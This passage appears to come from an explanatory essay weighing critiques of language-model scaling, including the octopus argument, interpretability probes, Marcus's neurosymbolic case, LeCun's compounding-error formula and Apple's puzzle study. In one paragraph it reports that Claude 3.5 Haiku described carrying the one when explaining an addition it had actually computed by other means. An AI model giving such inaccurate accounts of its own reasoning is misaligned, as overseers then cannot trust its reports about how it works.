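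The octopus also had much less to learn from than a language model does. It read the messages of two people who had apparently never discussed bear attacks, whereas a language model is trained on much of the internet, including advice from survivors, rangers and zoologists. Thorbecke concludes in the newspaper column *The next AI race exposes the limits of language* that language models have "proven far more grounded than critics expected", because written descriptions of getting one's feet wet contain enough patterns for a model to imitate an understanding of it. A defender of the octopus argument can reply that the model is passing on the rangers' understanding. Even so, A would get useful advice, and the test in the story was whether she got it.

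The second premise has held up less well. Many current models train on images as well as text, which connects words to something besides other words. Some receive output from tools, such as the result of running a program. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks connects code to what happens when a computer runs it.

Bender and Koller anticipated part of this. They accepted that a learner could conceivably acquire meaning if its training combined form with other data that represented the speaker's intent. They discussed unit tests, which are short checks that a piece of code returns the right output for a given input. They wrote that a learner able to interpret these tests would have partial grounding, meaning some connection between expressions and what they stand for. Reinforcement learning on code goes further, because the program runs. By their own standard, current models may learn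 some of what code means. This concession does not automatically extend to language about bears or grief, which no automatic checker can test.

Human feedback also complicates the premise. In the El Español interview *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), Bender says that chatbots seem human partly because AI companies hire people to write dialogues and possible answers. But these workers choose their answers based on what the questions mean, so their work gives the model evidence about intent that the octopus never had.

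### What researchers find inside models

A learner could in principle predict text from surface patterns alone. To test whether models do this, researchers have examined their activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes a sequence.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues did this in *Emergent World Representations* (2022) with a small transformer trained on move lists from Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs. Each token named a square, and the training data included neither the board nor the rules. After training on 20 million randomly generated games, the model proposed an illegal move about 0.01% of the time. Memorisation could not easily explain this, because a separate model trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still made almost no illegal moves in games with that opening.

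They then trained a probe, a small separate network, to read the state of each square from the model's activations. The probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time, against about 26% for a probe trained the same way on an untrained model. A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so they also altered the activations until the probe read a different board. The model's predictions switched to moves that were legal on the altered board. This happened even with boards that no real game could reach. The model therefore used an internal record of the board to choose its moves. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg later found that the record has a simpler form if researchers label discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

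Othello is an unusually favourable case because the moves fully determine the board, so only one w is possible in the formula above. Ordinary writing leaves many possibilities open, but some of the same methods still work. Gurnee and Tegmark, in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), used linear probes to recover the latitude and longitude of places around the world from the activations their names produced in Llama 2, a family of text models. For the largest model, the probes accounted for about 90% of the variation in location, though they did much worse for places within New York City.

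In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used circuit tracing to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They built a simplified stand-in for parts of the model from features that mostly correspond to recognisable concepts. They then traced how these features influenced one another on particular prompts, and checked the results by changing the original model's activations. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas on the way to the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, it answered "Sacramento". When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhyme words became active before it began the second line, and changing them changed how the line ended.

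Their study of addition bears directly on the 2020 claim. To add 36 and 59, the model ran two processes in parallel. One estimated the rough size of the answer, and the other worked out its last digit. When they asked how it had found the answer, it described carrying the one, as taught in schools. The model could therefore calculate, but its explanation was plausible text about how people add. Bender's warning about reading a mind into fluent words applies much better to that explanation than to the calculation.

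Other findings limit how far anyone should generalise from these cases. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Vafa, Chen and colleagues, in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), trained transformers on directions for Manhattan taxi journeys. The models nearly always produced legal turns, but the street maps implied by their routes contained impossible roads, which shows that a model can predict well with a badly distorted internal map. When the researchers forced occasional detours on a model trained on shortest routes, its success rate fell from nearly 100% to about two-thirds.

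Together, the experiments refute the idea that a model trained on sequences can only shuffle surface forms. They show internal structure that matches facts about a game, a map or a sum, and the Othello and Claude studies show that this structure affects the output. They do not show that a model intends to communicate. A feature for Texas is connected to other features, but whether it also refers to the actual state is a philosophical question. Mandelkern and Linzen, in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), argue that it might. A person can refer to a long-dead mathematician while knowing only his name, because a chain of earlier speakers leads back to him. If that is how reference works, a model trained on those speakers' text may be part of the same chain.

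### What the argument rules out

Defenders have a consistent reply, which is that neither useful behaviour nor an internal structure that produces it is understanding. Bender told El Español that there is no mind behind a chatbot's text and that people imagine one because they interpret language by thinking about the speaker. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and says it is unfounded to assume that learning and intelligence are computable at all. That challenges anyone who treats the assumption as proven, but it does not show that it is false.

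The reverse argument, that people are stochastic parrots too, is no stronger. A few days after ChatGPT's release, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". Bender answered, in a quote in *Linguist vs chatbots*, that people do not just spit out words by probability. *You Are Not a Parrot*, a commentary on a magazine profile of Bender, objects that her examples assume what they set out to prove, since human thought may itself be a statistical process in a neural network. This objection works better against the parrot comparison than against Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment, which rests on what the learner has access to and would apply even to a learner with a human brain.

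If understanding requires a mind with communicative intentions, no test score or circuit diagram can establish that a model has it. The argument then can't be refuted, but it also can't predict which tasks models will fail or whether next year's model will fix more software bugs. It does bear on how people should interpret a chatbot's words, whether they should trust its apparent sincerity, and whether it makes sense to form a bond with it. Gary Marcus's case for adding explicit symbols to neural networks is easier to test, because he names kinds of reasoning at which he expects networks without them to fail.

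To its credit, the 2020 version named specific tasks, though the result on addition contradicted it. The later version sometimes makes claims about ability again. In *Beyond the Hype*, Bender and Hanna write that chatbots cannot perform the range of functions they supposedly fulfil and that designers build them to impress. Their explanation is that readers read intelligence into the text. This mechanism is real and can explain why a chatbot seems wise or kind, or why an essay seems sound at first but not on a second reading.

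Readers' tendency to imagine a mind behind the text cannot account for results that a machine checks. A proof assistant, for example, is a program that accepts a proof only if every step is valid. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, reports that in 2026 AI systems found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in common software and wrote a computer-verified proof that seems to settle a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics. He doubts that superintelligence is imminent, but he does not count dismissing current systems as stochastic parrots as what he calls responsible scepticism. He is right about what these systems can do, though his evidence does not address whether they understand meaning.

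The form-and-meaning argument could still yield a useful forecast: models do worst where their training data rarely contains the necessary information, such as how a material feels when it is about to tear or what two colleagues silently agreed last week. This forecast can be tested, and it resembles the argument about rare skills in the skills theory of scaling. It would apply less as developers added cameras, robots or workplace records, so it describes a limit of particular training data rather than a permanent barrier.

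### Harms that need no theory of meaning

Much of *The AI Con* would stand even if Bender and Koller's argument failed. Bender and Hanna describe the arrests of Robert Williams and Porcha Woodruff in Detroit after facial recognition systems wrongly matched them to footage of thieves. They also describe how an algorithm set British students' grades in 2020, partly from the past results of other students at their schools. In both cases, the people in charge trusted an unreliable system and other people were harmed, whether or not machines can understand language. The India Forum (2025) agrees with the book most readily about such systems, and considers "AI con" a fair name for products that claim to predict social behaviour, such as software that flags children as being at risk in their own homes.

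Bender and Hanna's claims about labour depend only partly on what the systems can do. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 in part to avoid becoming what Bender and Hanna call babysitters for chatbots, and one member of the union's AI working group warned that studios could pay the lower rate for rewriting when a machine had produced the first draft. An employer can cut pay this way even if the draft is poor. Publishers Weekly's review of *The AI Con* highlights the related point that "driverless" taxis usually need help from remote human drivers. But Bender and Hanna also promise readers that AI will not take their jobs, and that promise does depend on what the systems can do. If they have underestimated the systems, their worries about workers become more pressing.

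The same is true of energy and corporate power. If larger models keep improving, companies have more reason to build data centres, and the firms that can afford them gain more influence. A critic who cares most about these harms therefore gains little by insisting that the technology does not work.

Reviewers mostly praised the book for its account of the industry. Scroll.in also commends the book's explanation of how models work and says the authors meet AI hype with "immovable scepticism", apparently meaning this as a compliment. *They Are Brilliant Plagiarists*, a favourable essay, accepts the book's phrase "synthetic text extruding machines" and attributes a chatbot's programming ability to the code in its training data, "ready to be copied and rearranged". Copying and rearranging may explain much routine programming, but it does not explain why the rearranged code runs correctly, which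 anyone forecasting what models will be able to do next needs to understand.

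## Gary Marcus: scaling will not produce reasoning

Gary Marcus quotes the phrase "stochastic parrots" with approval, but his case against scaling is mainly about reasoning. As a remedy, he proposes combining neural networks with symbol manipulation, the rule-following method of ordinary computer programs. He set out his case in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in Nautilus in March 2022. Deep learning, the method behind language models, means training neural networks with many layers. Marcus had given similar warnings before. In *Deep Learning* (2018), he wrote that the method "may well be approaching a wall" and cited his own article from 2012.

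### The argument of 2022

Marcus objected that the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues describe how well a model predicts words, which is not the same as comprehension. He is right about the formulas. He added that scaling laws are observed regularities that might not hold forever, more like Moore's law, the long trend in computer chips, than like gravity. That is also correct, but the possibility that a trend will end is no reason to expect it to end soon.

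He therefore needed evidence that scaling was already faltering. He cited DeepMind's work on Gopher, where larger models had made less progress on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, and a Google paper that he took to show that size made models more fluent but no more trustworthy. The Gopher evidence soon looked weaker, because the Chinchilla experiment showed that Gopher was too large for the amount of text it was trained on. Some of Gopher's weakness therefore came from a poor split of computing power between model size and training text, though Chinchilla's higher score on a multiple-choice test is little evidence about toxicity or truthfulness.

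The rest of the essay is about symbols. A symbol is a code that stands for something, as the binary number 01000001 stands for the letter A. A program manipulates symbols by applying operations to variables. Given x = y + 2 and y = 12, it replaces y with 12 and gets x = 14. The same steps work for any other value of y, including numbers nobody has tried. Marcus thinks that reliable reasoning needs rules of this kind, and that neural networks only approximate them from examples.

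Marcus gave a clear example in an interview with Leah Hoffmann, *'Not on the Best Path'*. In the 1990s he trained small networks to repeat a number, using only even numbers written in binary. They could repeat some even numbers they had not seen, but they consistently failed on odd ones. Every even number in binary ends in 0, so training never required the networks to produce a final 1. Given 7 (111 in binary), such a network will tend to answer 6 (110). A program with the rule "copy the input" would repeat odd numbers correctly.

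This mechanism is real, and it predicts that networks will fail on inputs unlike their training data. It does not predict that progress will stop at any particular model size. Training on more even numbers would not have helped Marcus's networks, but training on odd ones would have, and a model trained on much of the internet has seen far more kinds of input. His networks also failed partly because they had separate connections for each digit, so what they learned about one digit did not carry over to the next, whereas a transformer applies the same parameters at every position in a text.

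Marcus's main evidence that symbols do better was the 2021 NetHack Challenge, a contest between programs that play a dungeon game. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by 3 to 1. He suspected it won because NetHack generates a new dungeon for every game, which leaves nothing to memorise. But programmers had written the winner's rules specifically for NetHack, so the result shows the value of expert knowledge of the game at least as much as the value of symbols.

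### What became of the failures

In one of the essay's examples, a thirsty person with a cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story with "drink it. You are now dead." Three months later, the blogger Scott Alexander gave the same story to a newer version of GPT-3, as he describes in *My Bet* (2022). In its continuation, the person took a sip to see whether the grape juice had spoiled the taste.

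Alexander gave a newer model 15 prompts that Marcus had used against earlier models. It got between five and seven right of the nine that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly the answers are marked. He gave it four and a half out of six on those that the original GPT-3 had failed. In 2023 GPT-4 answered all 15 correctly in an informal test. The prompts were public by then, so GPT-4 may have seen them in training, though it did just as well on a couple of reworded versions. Alexander credited the improvement to size, but his test could not establish that because OpenAI had also begun training its GPT-3 models to follow instructions.

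Marcus's other examples have fared differently:

- **Arithmetic and reasoning.** Marcus wrote that deep learning struggled even with arithmetic, but Claude 3.5 Haiku can add two-digit numbers without a calculator. In March 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth, whom Willison (2026) quotes, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks. He called it a "dramatic advance in automatic deduction".
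- **Invented facts.** The essay quoted an OpenAI model's claim that, according to some experts, eating a sock helps the brain recover from meditation. Models still invent things. In 2025 Marcus pointed to a paper on tariffs, written with OpenAI's Deep Research tool, that apparently contained made-up numbers.
- **Driving.** A Tesla had failed to recognise a person holding a stop sign in the road. Driverless taxis now carry passengers and drive themselves for nearly all of a trip, though remote staff occasionally advise them in unusual situations.
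- **Radiology.** Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had said in 2016 that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years. Marcus noted that by 2022 it had not replaced a single one. This counts against Hinton's forecast, but does not show what larger models cannot do.

Marcus accepts that later models fixed many of the failures he found. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, he asked what it means when "the things that we break get better over time". He offered to bet that he and his co-author Ernest Davis could find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day of getting access to GPT-4. Alexander declined in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* because he expected them to succeed. Marcus could have won the bet even if failures had become much rarer, so it would not have tested their disagreement.

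Marcus has proposed a better test. He told Leah Hoffmann that he would be impressed by a system that could watch a film that wasn't in its training data and explain the characters' motives, the jokes and the irony as reliably as an average person. A researcher could turn this into a benchmark because it specifies both an ability and a standard.

### The slowdown reports of November 2024

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on its predecessors far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and might not beat earlier models at coding. Marcus responded at once in *CONFIRMED*, declaring that "scaling is running out" and that language models had reached a point of diminishing returns. Reuters then reported delays and disappointing results at several leading companies. It also reported that Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and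 prominent advocate of scaling, had said that gains from larger pretraining had levelled off.

The scaling laws predicted diminishing returns from the start. Under Kaplan's formula for computation, a tenfold increase lowers the loss by about 11%, and lowering it by another 11% takes another tenfold increase. A properly conducted training run whose loss came out above the predicted curve would be evidence against the law, but the complaints about Orion were about its performance on tasks, not its loss.

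The journalist Garrison Lovely thought the same reports showed only that returns from larger pretraining were levelling off, not that deep learning as a whole had hit a wall. He had no reason to play the news down, since he had predicted in June 2024 that the next generation of models would bring a smaller jump than GPT-4 had. One explanation in the reports was a shortage of good training text. Companies had added text written by models, which made new models resemble old ones. Lovely also noted that Sutskever's new company had much less money than its rivals and would benefit if people believed that size mattered less.

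Lovely saw a possible way forward in o1, an OpenAI model that uses extra inference compute to reason before answering. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, had told an audience that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds improved its play as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. But Lovely had doubts about the cost, because OpenAI charged six times as much for the preview version of o1 as for GPT-4o, and its own chart showed that steady gains required exponentially more computation. He expected progress to slow, but would not bet against it.

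Lovely's reading has held up better than Marcus's headline. METR's time-horizon estimates kept rising, from minutes for GPT-4 to hours for Claude Opus 4.6. By then, developers had supplemented pretraining with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and more inference compute. Abilities did not stall, though Marcus can fairly say that the gains required more than scaling up pretraining.

In February 2025 Marcus assessed his own essay in *Five ways in which the last 3 months ... have vindicated "Deep learning is hitting a wall"*. He conceded that it "didn't anticipate how well a system like Deep Research might work", but called it "bang on" in most other respects. He also considered GPT-4, released a year after the essay, broadly consistent with it, because he had been agnostic about how many more leaps would come. He judged the essay generously, since a warning about a wall is of little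 use if it is compatible with any number of further leaps.

### Whether tools prove him right

Marcus now argues that recent progress came from the combination he had recommended, which he calls neurosymbolic AI. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he points out that in 2023 OpenAI began letting its models call a code interpreter, a program that runs code. He also cites a chart from the launch of xAI's Grok 4 that shows scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark. As he reads it, extra training brought shrinking gains, while tools raised the scores dramatically.

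In April 2026, after Claude Code's source code leaked, Marcus described a 3,167-line file at the program's centre in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*. The file has 486 branch points where the program follows fixed rules to choose what to do. He concluded that Claude Code is better "because it is neurosymbolic", not because of scaling. In May, Marcus (2026) counted 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code.

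A 2022 exchange in the magazine Noema helps show how far this vindicates Marcus. In *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, Browning and LeCun wrote that the real dispute was whether people must build symbol manipulation into a system or a network can learn it. They took Marcus to want a hand-coded module on top of a neural network. Marcus denied this in *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*. He said that he had never ruled out learning, that nobody in the field thought the job was so simple, and that "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid". By that standard, a model that learns to use a code interpreter is a hybrid. The interpreter also does what he said symbols would do, since a model that writes a program to multiply two numbers gets an exact answer.

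However, the neural network does most of what early symbolic AI could not. It interprets a vague request, identifies a program that would help and writes it. Browning and LeCun recall that researchers once tried to turn experts' knowledge into rules by hand and found it slow, expensive and often impossible. Writing a working program also requires keeping track of variables and nested conditions, which is a form of symbol manipulation. In his reply, Marcus had judged that the deep-learning systems of the time neither started with reliable machinery for symbol manipulation nor acquired it. Later models write long programs, which is evidence against extending that judgment to them, even if an interpreter catches some of their mistakes.

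The label "neurosymbolic" also covers too much. A reader of Marcus's newsletter agreed that conventional software had improved coding agents but denied that this made them neurosymbolic. Browning and LeCun had dismissed as "semantics" the question of whether the code needed to run a network makes it a hybrid. Almost every commercial AI product contains ordinary software, so if combining a network with such software is enough to make a product neurosymbolic, almost no successful product could be evidence against Marcus.

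Counting lines of code cannot show what caused the improvement either. For that, researchers would need to run old and new models in the same harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, and then run the same model with and without the harness. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus called Claude Code "in particular version 4.6" genuinely impressive. Because 4.6 is the model's version number, not the harness's, his remark suggests that the model matters a great deal.

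The same post describes a controlled comparison by Timothy Duggan and colleagues at Tufts University. They tested three robot systems on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack one piece at a time without placing a larger piece on a smaller one. Two were learned models that turn images and instructions into movements, and the third combined a neural network with a symbolic planner.

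| Task | Hybrid with planner | Learned models |
|---|---|---|
| Three blocks | 95% success | 34% for the better one |
| Four blocks, not seen before | 78% success | Both failed |

The hybrid also used nearly a hundred times less energy. Marcus's mechanism predicts this result, because the same rule solves the puzzle at any height. But people knew the rules in advance, and Marcus acknowledges that the hybrid was purpose-built. The experiment supports adding a planner where someone can specify the problem exactly. It does not test language models that write their own code.

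Symbols can also reduce the need for data. In Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025), AI researcher Jiayuan Mao described a task in which a system answers questions such as whether one object is behind another. A pure neural network needed 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy. Her hybrid needed a tenth as many for the same accuracy, and reached 92% with 7,000.

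Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks that adding hand-crafted symbolic parts is "probably a mistake". He argues that since the 1950s, methods that use large amounts of computation to search and learn have repeatedly beaten methods built on human insight. His objection applies more to the Tufts planner than to a code interpreter, which contains no human advice about the problem being solved. In a survey of a leading AI association's members, most respondents disagreed that neural networks alone would be enough to match human intelligence.

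### Whether anyone proposed pure scaling

Marcus's target was the slogan "scale is all you need", which was popular enough to appear on T-shirts. In *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead*, Marcus says that Sam Altman likened scaling laws to laws of the universe and bet OpenAI on them. Altman encouraged high hopes. Marcus recalls that Altman wrote "AGI is going to be wild" less than an hour after OpenAI released an image generator in 2022. Around the same time, in an apparent jibe at Marcus, Altman tweeted, "Give me the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic." Altman did not claim in either remark that larger pretraining would be enough.

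Sutskever's earlier view was also broader than the slogan. In a passage that Marcus quotes, the journalist Karen Hao writes that Sutskever and Hinton blamed deep learning's flaws on imperfect network design as well as on too little data and computation, and expected better networks to help. Marcus was attacking a real slogan that helped to justify enormous spending, but even in 2022 OpenAI was not relying on pretraining alone. The model that recommended eating socks had received further training from human feedback.

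Sutskever and Altman later put more emphasis on new ideas. Sutskever told Reuters in 2024 that the field was "back in the age of wonder and discovery", and added that scaling the right thing mattered more than ever. Altman claimed in early 2025 that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. Fourteen months later, he bet that someone would find an architecture that improved on the transformer as much as the transformer had improved on LSTMs, an older design for processing sequences. Marcus called this a retrenchment in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*. But in the words Marcus quotes, Altman predicts that a better architecture exists without conceding that AGI requires one.

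In May 2026, Marcus (2026) wrote that his 2022 essay had argued only that scaling pure language models would not lead to AGI, and that its substance was "100% correct". Whether he is right depends on what counts as scaling. If it means only enlarging pretraining, the evidence so far supports him, although developers turned to other methods before anyone could see how far pretraining alone would go. If it includes the computation used for reinforcement learning and inference, then scaling has produced much better reasoning, and the essay's title was wrong.

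Marcus sees some of these newer methods as support for his view. He counts DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, as partly neurosymbolic because its developers used fixed rules to check some of its answers in training. But those rules only determined which answers earned a reward, and the trained network can work through a problem without them. R1 is therefore better evidence that a neural network can learn to reason than that it needs symbolic machinery to do so.

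Altman told sceptics in a 2026 appearance at Stanford that betting against the scaling of language models "feels quite misguided", according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*. He cited an OpenAI model that had disproved a mathematical conjecture. He also granted that language models "seem much worse than people" on very long tasks that demand good judgment. Code interpreters offer limited help with such tasks because they run whatever program the model writes.

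## LeCun and Apple: failure over long chains of steps

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, also expects language models to fail at long tasks, but for a reason unrelated to symbols. Language models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token at a time. LeCun argues that every token carries a small risk of taking the answer off course, so a long answer will almost certainly go wrong. In 2025 a team at Apple reported that models trained to reason at length failed completely on puzzles above a certain complexity. Both critiques describe how models should fail, so researchers can check whether they fail that way.

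### Errors that multiply

LeCun has presented the argument since at least March 2023. In lecture slides, LeCun (2024) wrote that autoregressive models "are doomed" and defined e as the probability that any token takes the model outside the set of correct answers. If every token carries that risk independently, the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

With e = 0.01, a 500-token answer, about a page of text, has a 0.7% chance of being correct. LeCun was still using the formula in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. In April 2026, Brown University (2026) quoted him calling the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". His company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to develop an alternative that learns how the world works from images, video and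 other data.

The formula does not imply that progress will stop. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the chance of a correct answer falls to a half after about 70 tokens if e is 1%, and after about 700 if e is 0.1%. Halving the error rate doubles the length of answer a model can manage. LeCun accepts that training lowers e but holds that it can never eliminate the problem. Even if he is right, the manageable length keeps growing as long as e keeps falling, so progress would plateau only if something stopped e from falling. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he gives a partial reason why it might stop, which is that developers can train a model on perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, but the rest are too varied to cover. This would keep e high for unusual requests but would not stop it from falling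 for familiar ones.

Miranda lists three assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. LeCun himself calls independence "a very strong assumption".

The error rate is unlikely to be constant, because some tokens matter much more than others. A participant in *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, an online discussion of the argument, points out that there are usually many acceptable ways to word an answer. Another adds that long documents tend to divide into sections that depend little on each other. Majumdar derives an upper bound on the accumulated error when tokens depend mainly on their near neighbours, and a lower bound when distant parts of the output depend on each other.

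Recovery changes the arithmetic most. If a model catches and corrects 99% of its errors, the effective error rate drops from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, and the 500-token answer succeeds 95% of the time. Miranda also describes a process that can leave the right course and return to it. Let r be the chance of returning at each step. In the long run, the probability of being on course settles at

r / (r + e)

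With e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, that is 91%, whether the answer has 500 tokens or 50,000. Miranda proposes testing whether real systems follow this pattern or LeCun's, especially when they work with a verifier such as a proof assistant, but reports no results.

Participants in the online discussion disagreed about whether models recover from mistakes. One argued against LeCun that models already revise wrong answers when they reason in writing. Another replied that a model trained to imitate good text sees few examples of recovering from a mistake. By this reasoning, the model should cope with slips in grammar, because the internet is full of small slips followed by correct text, but do worse at writing scientific papers, because scientists rarely publish their false starts. In a chess game described in the discussion, GPT-4 played legal moves for more than 20 turns and then suggested three options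 that were all illegal.

This defence of LeCun changes his argument, because the cause of failure becomes learning by imitation rather than producing one token at a time. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks offers a remedy, because the model trains on its own attempts, including its mistakes, and can earn a reward by recovering from them.

### Apple's four puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, studied reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They chose four puzzles that a simulator could check move by move, and raised the difficulty by adding pieces:

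- Tower of Hanoi, the stacking puzzle that Duggan's robots attempted, takes at least 2^n − 1 moves with n disks.
- In Checker Jumping, the player swaps n red and n blue checkers along a line with one empty space, which takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With three pairs, the solution takes 11 moves.
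- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

Apple's researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with its standard counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. They also measured the accuracy of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and of a smaller version of R1. They analysed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size, and let the Claude and DeepSeek models write up to 64,000 tokens.

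On the easiest puzzles, the standard models matched or beat the reasoning models while using fewer tokens. The reasoning models pulled ahead at medium difficulty. On the hardest puzzles, accuracy fell to zero for both kinds. The reasoning models at first used more tokens as the puzzles grew, but close to the point of collapse they began to use fewer, even though they mostly had plenty of their token budget left. This drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude. For Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, the researchers also put the solution method in the prompt, so that a model only had to follow it, but accuracy collapsed at about the same point.

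Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current methods may be running into fundamental barriers to general reasoning. But in Tower of Hanoi, even a small constant error rate per move would cause a sharp collapse in accuracy, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. This table applies LeCun's formula to moves instead of tokens.

| Disks | Moves | Success with a 1% error rate per move | Success with a 0.1% error rate per move |
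|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0% | 2% |

A model that gets 1% of moves wrong will usually solve the puzzle with five disks but almost never with ten, even though it reasons the same way in both cases. Cutting its error rate to 0.1% postpones the collapse by only three or four disks.

Other results from the same experiments do not fit a constant error rate. In Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks, but went wrong before the 50th with 12. It solved the 31-move version almost every time, yet failed the 11-move River Crossing after about four valid moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing puzzles with more pairs are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few examples. If so, familiarity matters more than length, as the skills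 theory of scaling would predict.

Random sampling does not explain the collapse either, because R1 did slightly worse without it. At a temperature of zero, where a model always chooses its most probable token, R1 collapsed at eight disks. With ordinary random sampling, it solved 18% of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine. The errors therefore came mainly from the tokens to which the model gave the highest probability.

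### What the replies changed

In the same month, Lawsen (2025) published a critical comment, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, and credited Claude Opus with most of the writing. Two of Lawsen's objections were to the puzzles themselves. Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves, which at about 10 tokens per move require roughly 330,000 tokens, five times the limit. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people, yet the researchers had counted the models' answers to these puzzles as failures.

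Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. Their main result does not depend on either. The reasoning models' accuracy begins to collapse at seven or eight disks, and the full list of moves for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens. The first wrong move typically comes around move 40 of 255.

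Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the token limit and suggests that the models cut their answers short. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continued but that it would stop there to avoid making the answer too long. Stopping early could explain why models wrote less on harder puzzles, but not why they made a wrong move 40 moves in.

Lawsen also asked four models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. The test involved few trials, and only one of the four models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was among those in Apple's study. The program is also a textbook exercise that probably appeared many times in the models' training data. Still, the result suggests that a model can write down the method correctly yet make mistakes when it works through hundreds of moves itself. Apple's experiment with the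 method in the prompt supports the same conclusion.

Whether this counts as a failure of reasoning depends partly on the definition. Shojaee and colleagues ruled out tools because they wanted to test the model's own reasoning, which is fair for that purpose. But a forecast of what AI systems will do at work should count the program, because an agent with a code interpreter could run it. River Crossing is better evidence for Apple's view, because eleven moves are too few for output limits to matter or for small, independent errors to build up.

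The replies therefore don't refute Apple's finding that models make mistakes in long, exact procedures well within their output limits. The suggestion that models face a fundamental barrier has much less support. Shojaee and colleagues tested a single generation of models, so their results cannot show whether the point of collapse moves as models improve.

### How one mistake leads to another

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied the same weakness in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, using a much simpler task and some newer models. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first step right nearly every time.

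Their analysis turns LeCun's formula around. If p is the accuracy per step, the number of steps that a model can complete without a mistake, with probability s, is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. With 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing a 693-step task. A benchmark made of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point, even though the model could complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. So the equation LeCun uses to argue that language models are doomed also shows why small gains in accuracy can be so valuable.

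In the first experiment, the models answered without writing out their reasoning. Even the best, a version of Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Larger models in each family lasted for more turns, and the gains did not seem to diminish with size, though there were at most four sizes to compare.

However, the error rate rose as the task went on rather than staying constant. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers so that all were correct. Accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which they attribute to the growing length of the record. They then inserted wrong answers, and the more they inserted, the further accuracy fell. They call this effect self-conditioning. A model that has learned to continue text in the most probable way may continue a record full of errors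 with another error. Larger models handled long records better, but their own earlier mistakes still lowered their accuracy.

Self-conditioning begins only after the first mistake, so it cannot lower the chance of a flawless run, but it does make recovery harder. LeCun was right to be pessimistic about recovery for models that answer without reasoning.

Qwen3 models no longer showed the effect when their reasoning mode was switched on. They were equally accurate at turn 100 however many of their earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible causes. Reinforcement learning may have made the models less inclined to continue the text in the most probable way, or the models may have worked out each turn afresh because the record did not include their earlier reasoning. Models that did not reason also did better when earlier turns were deleted.

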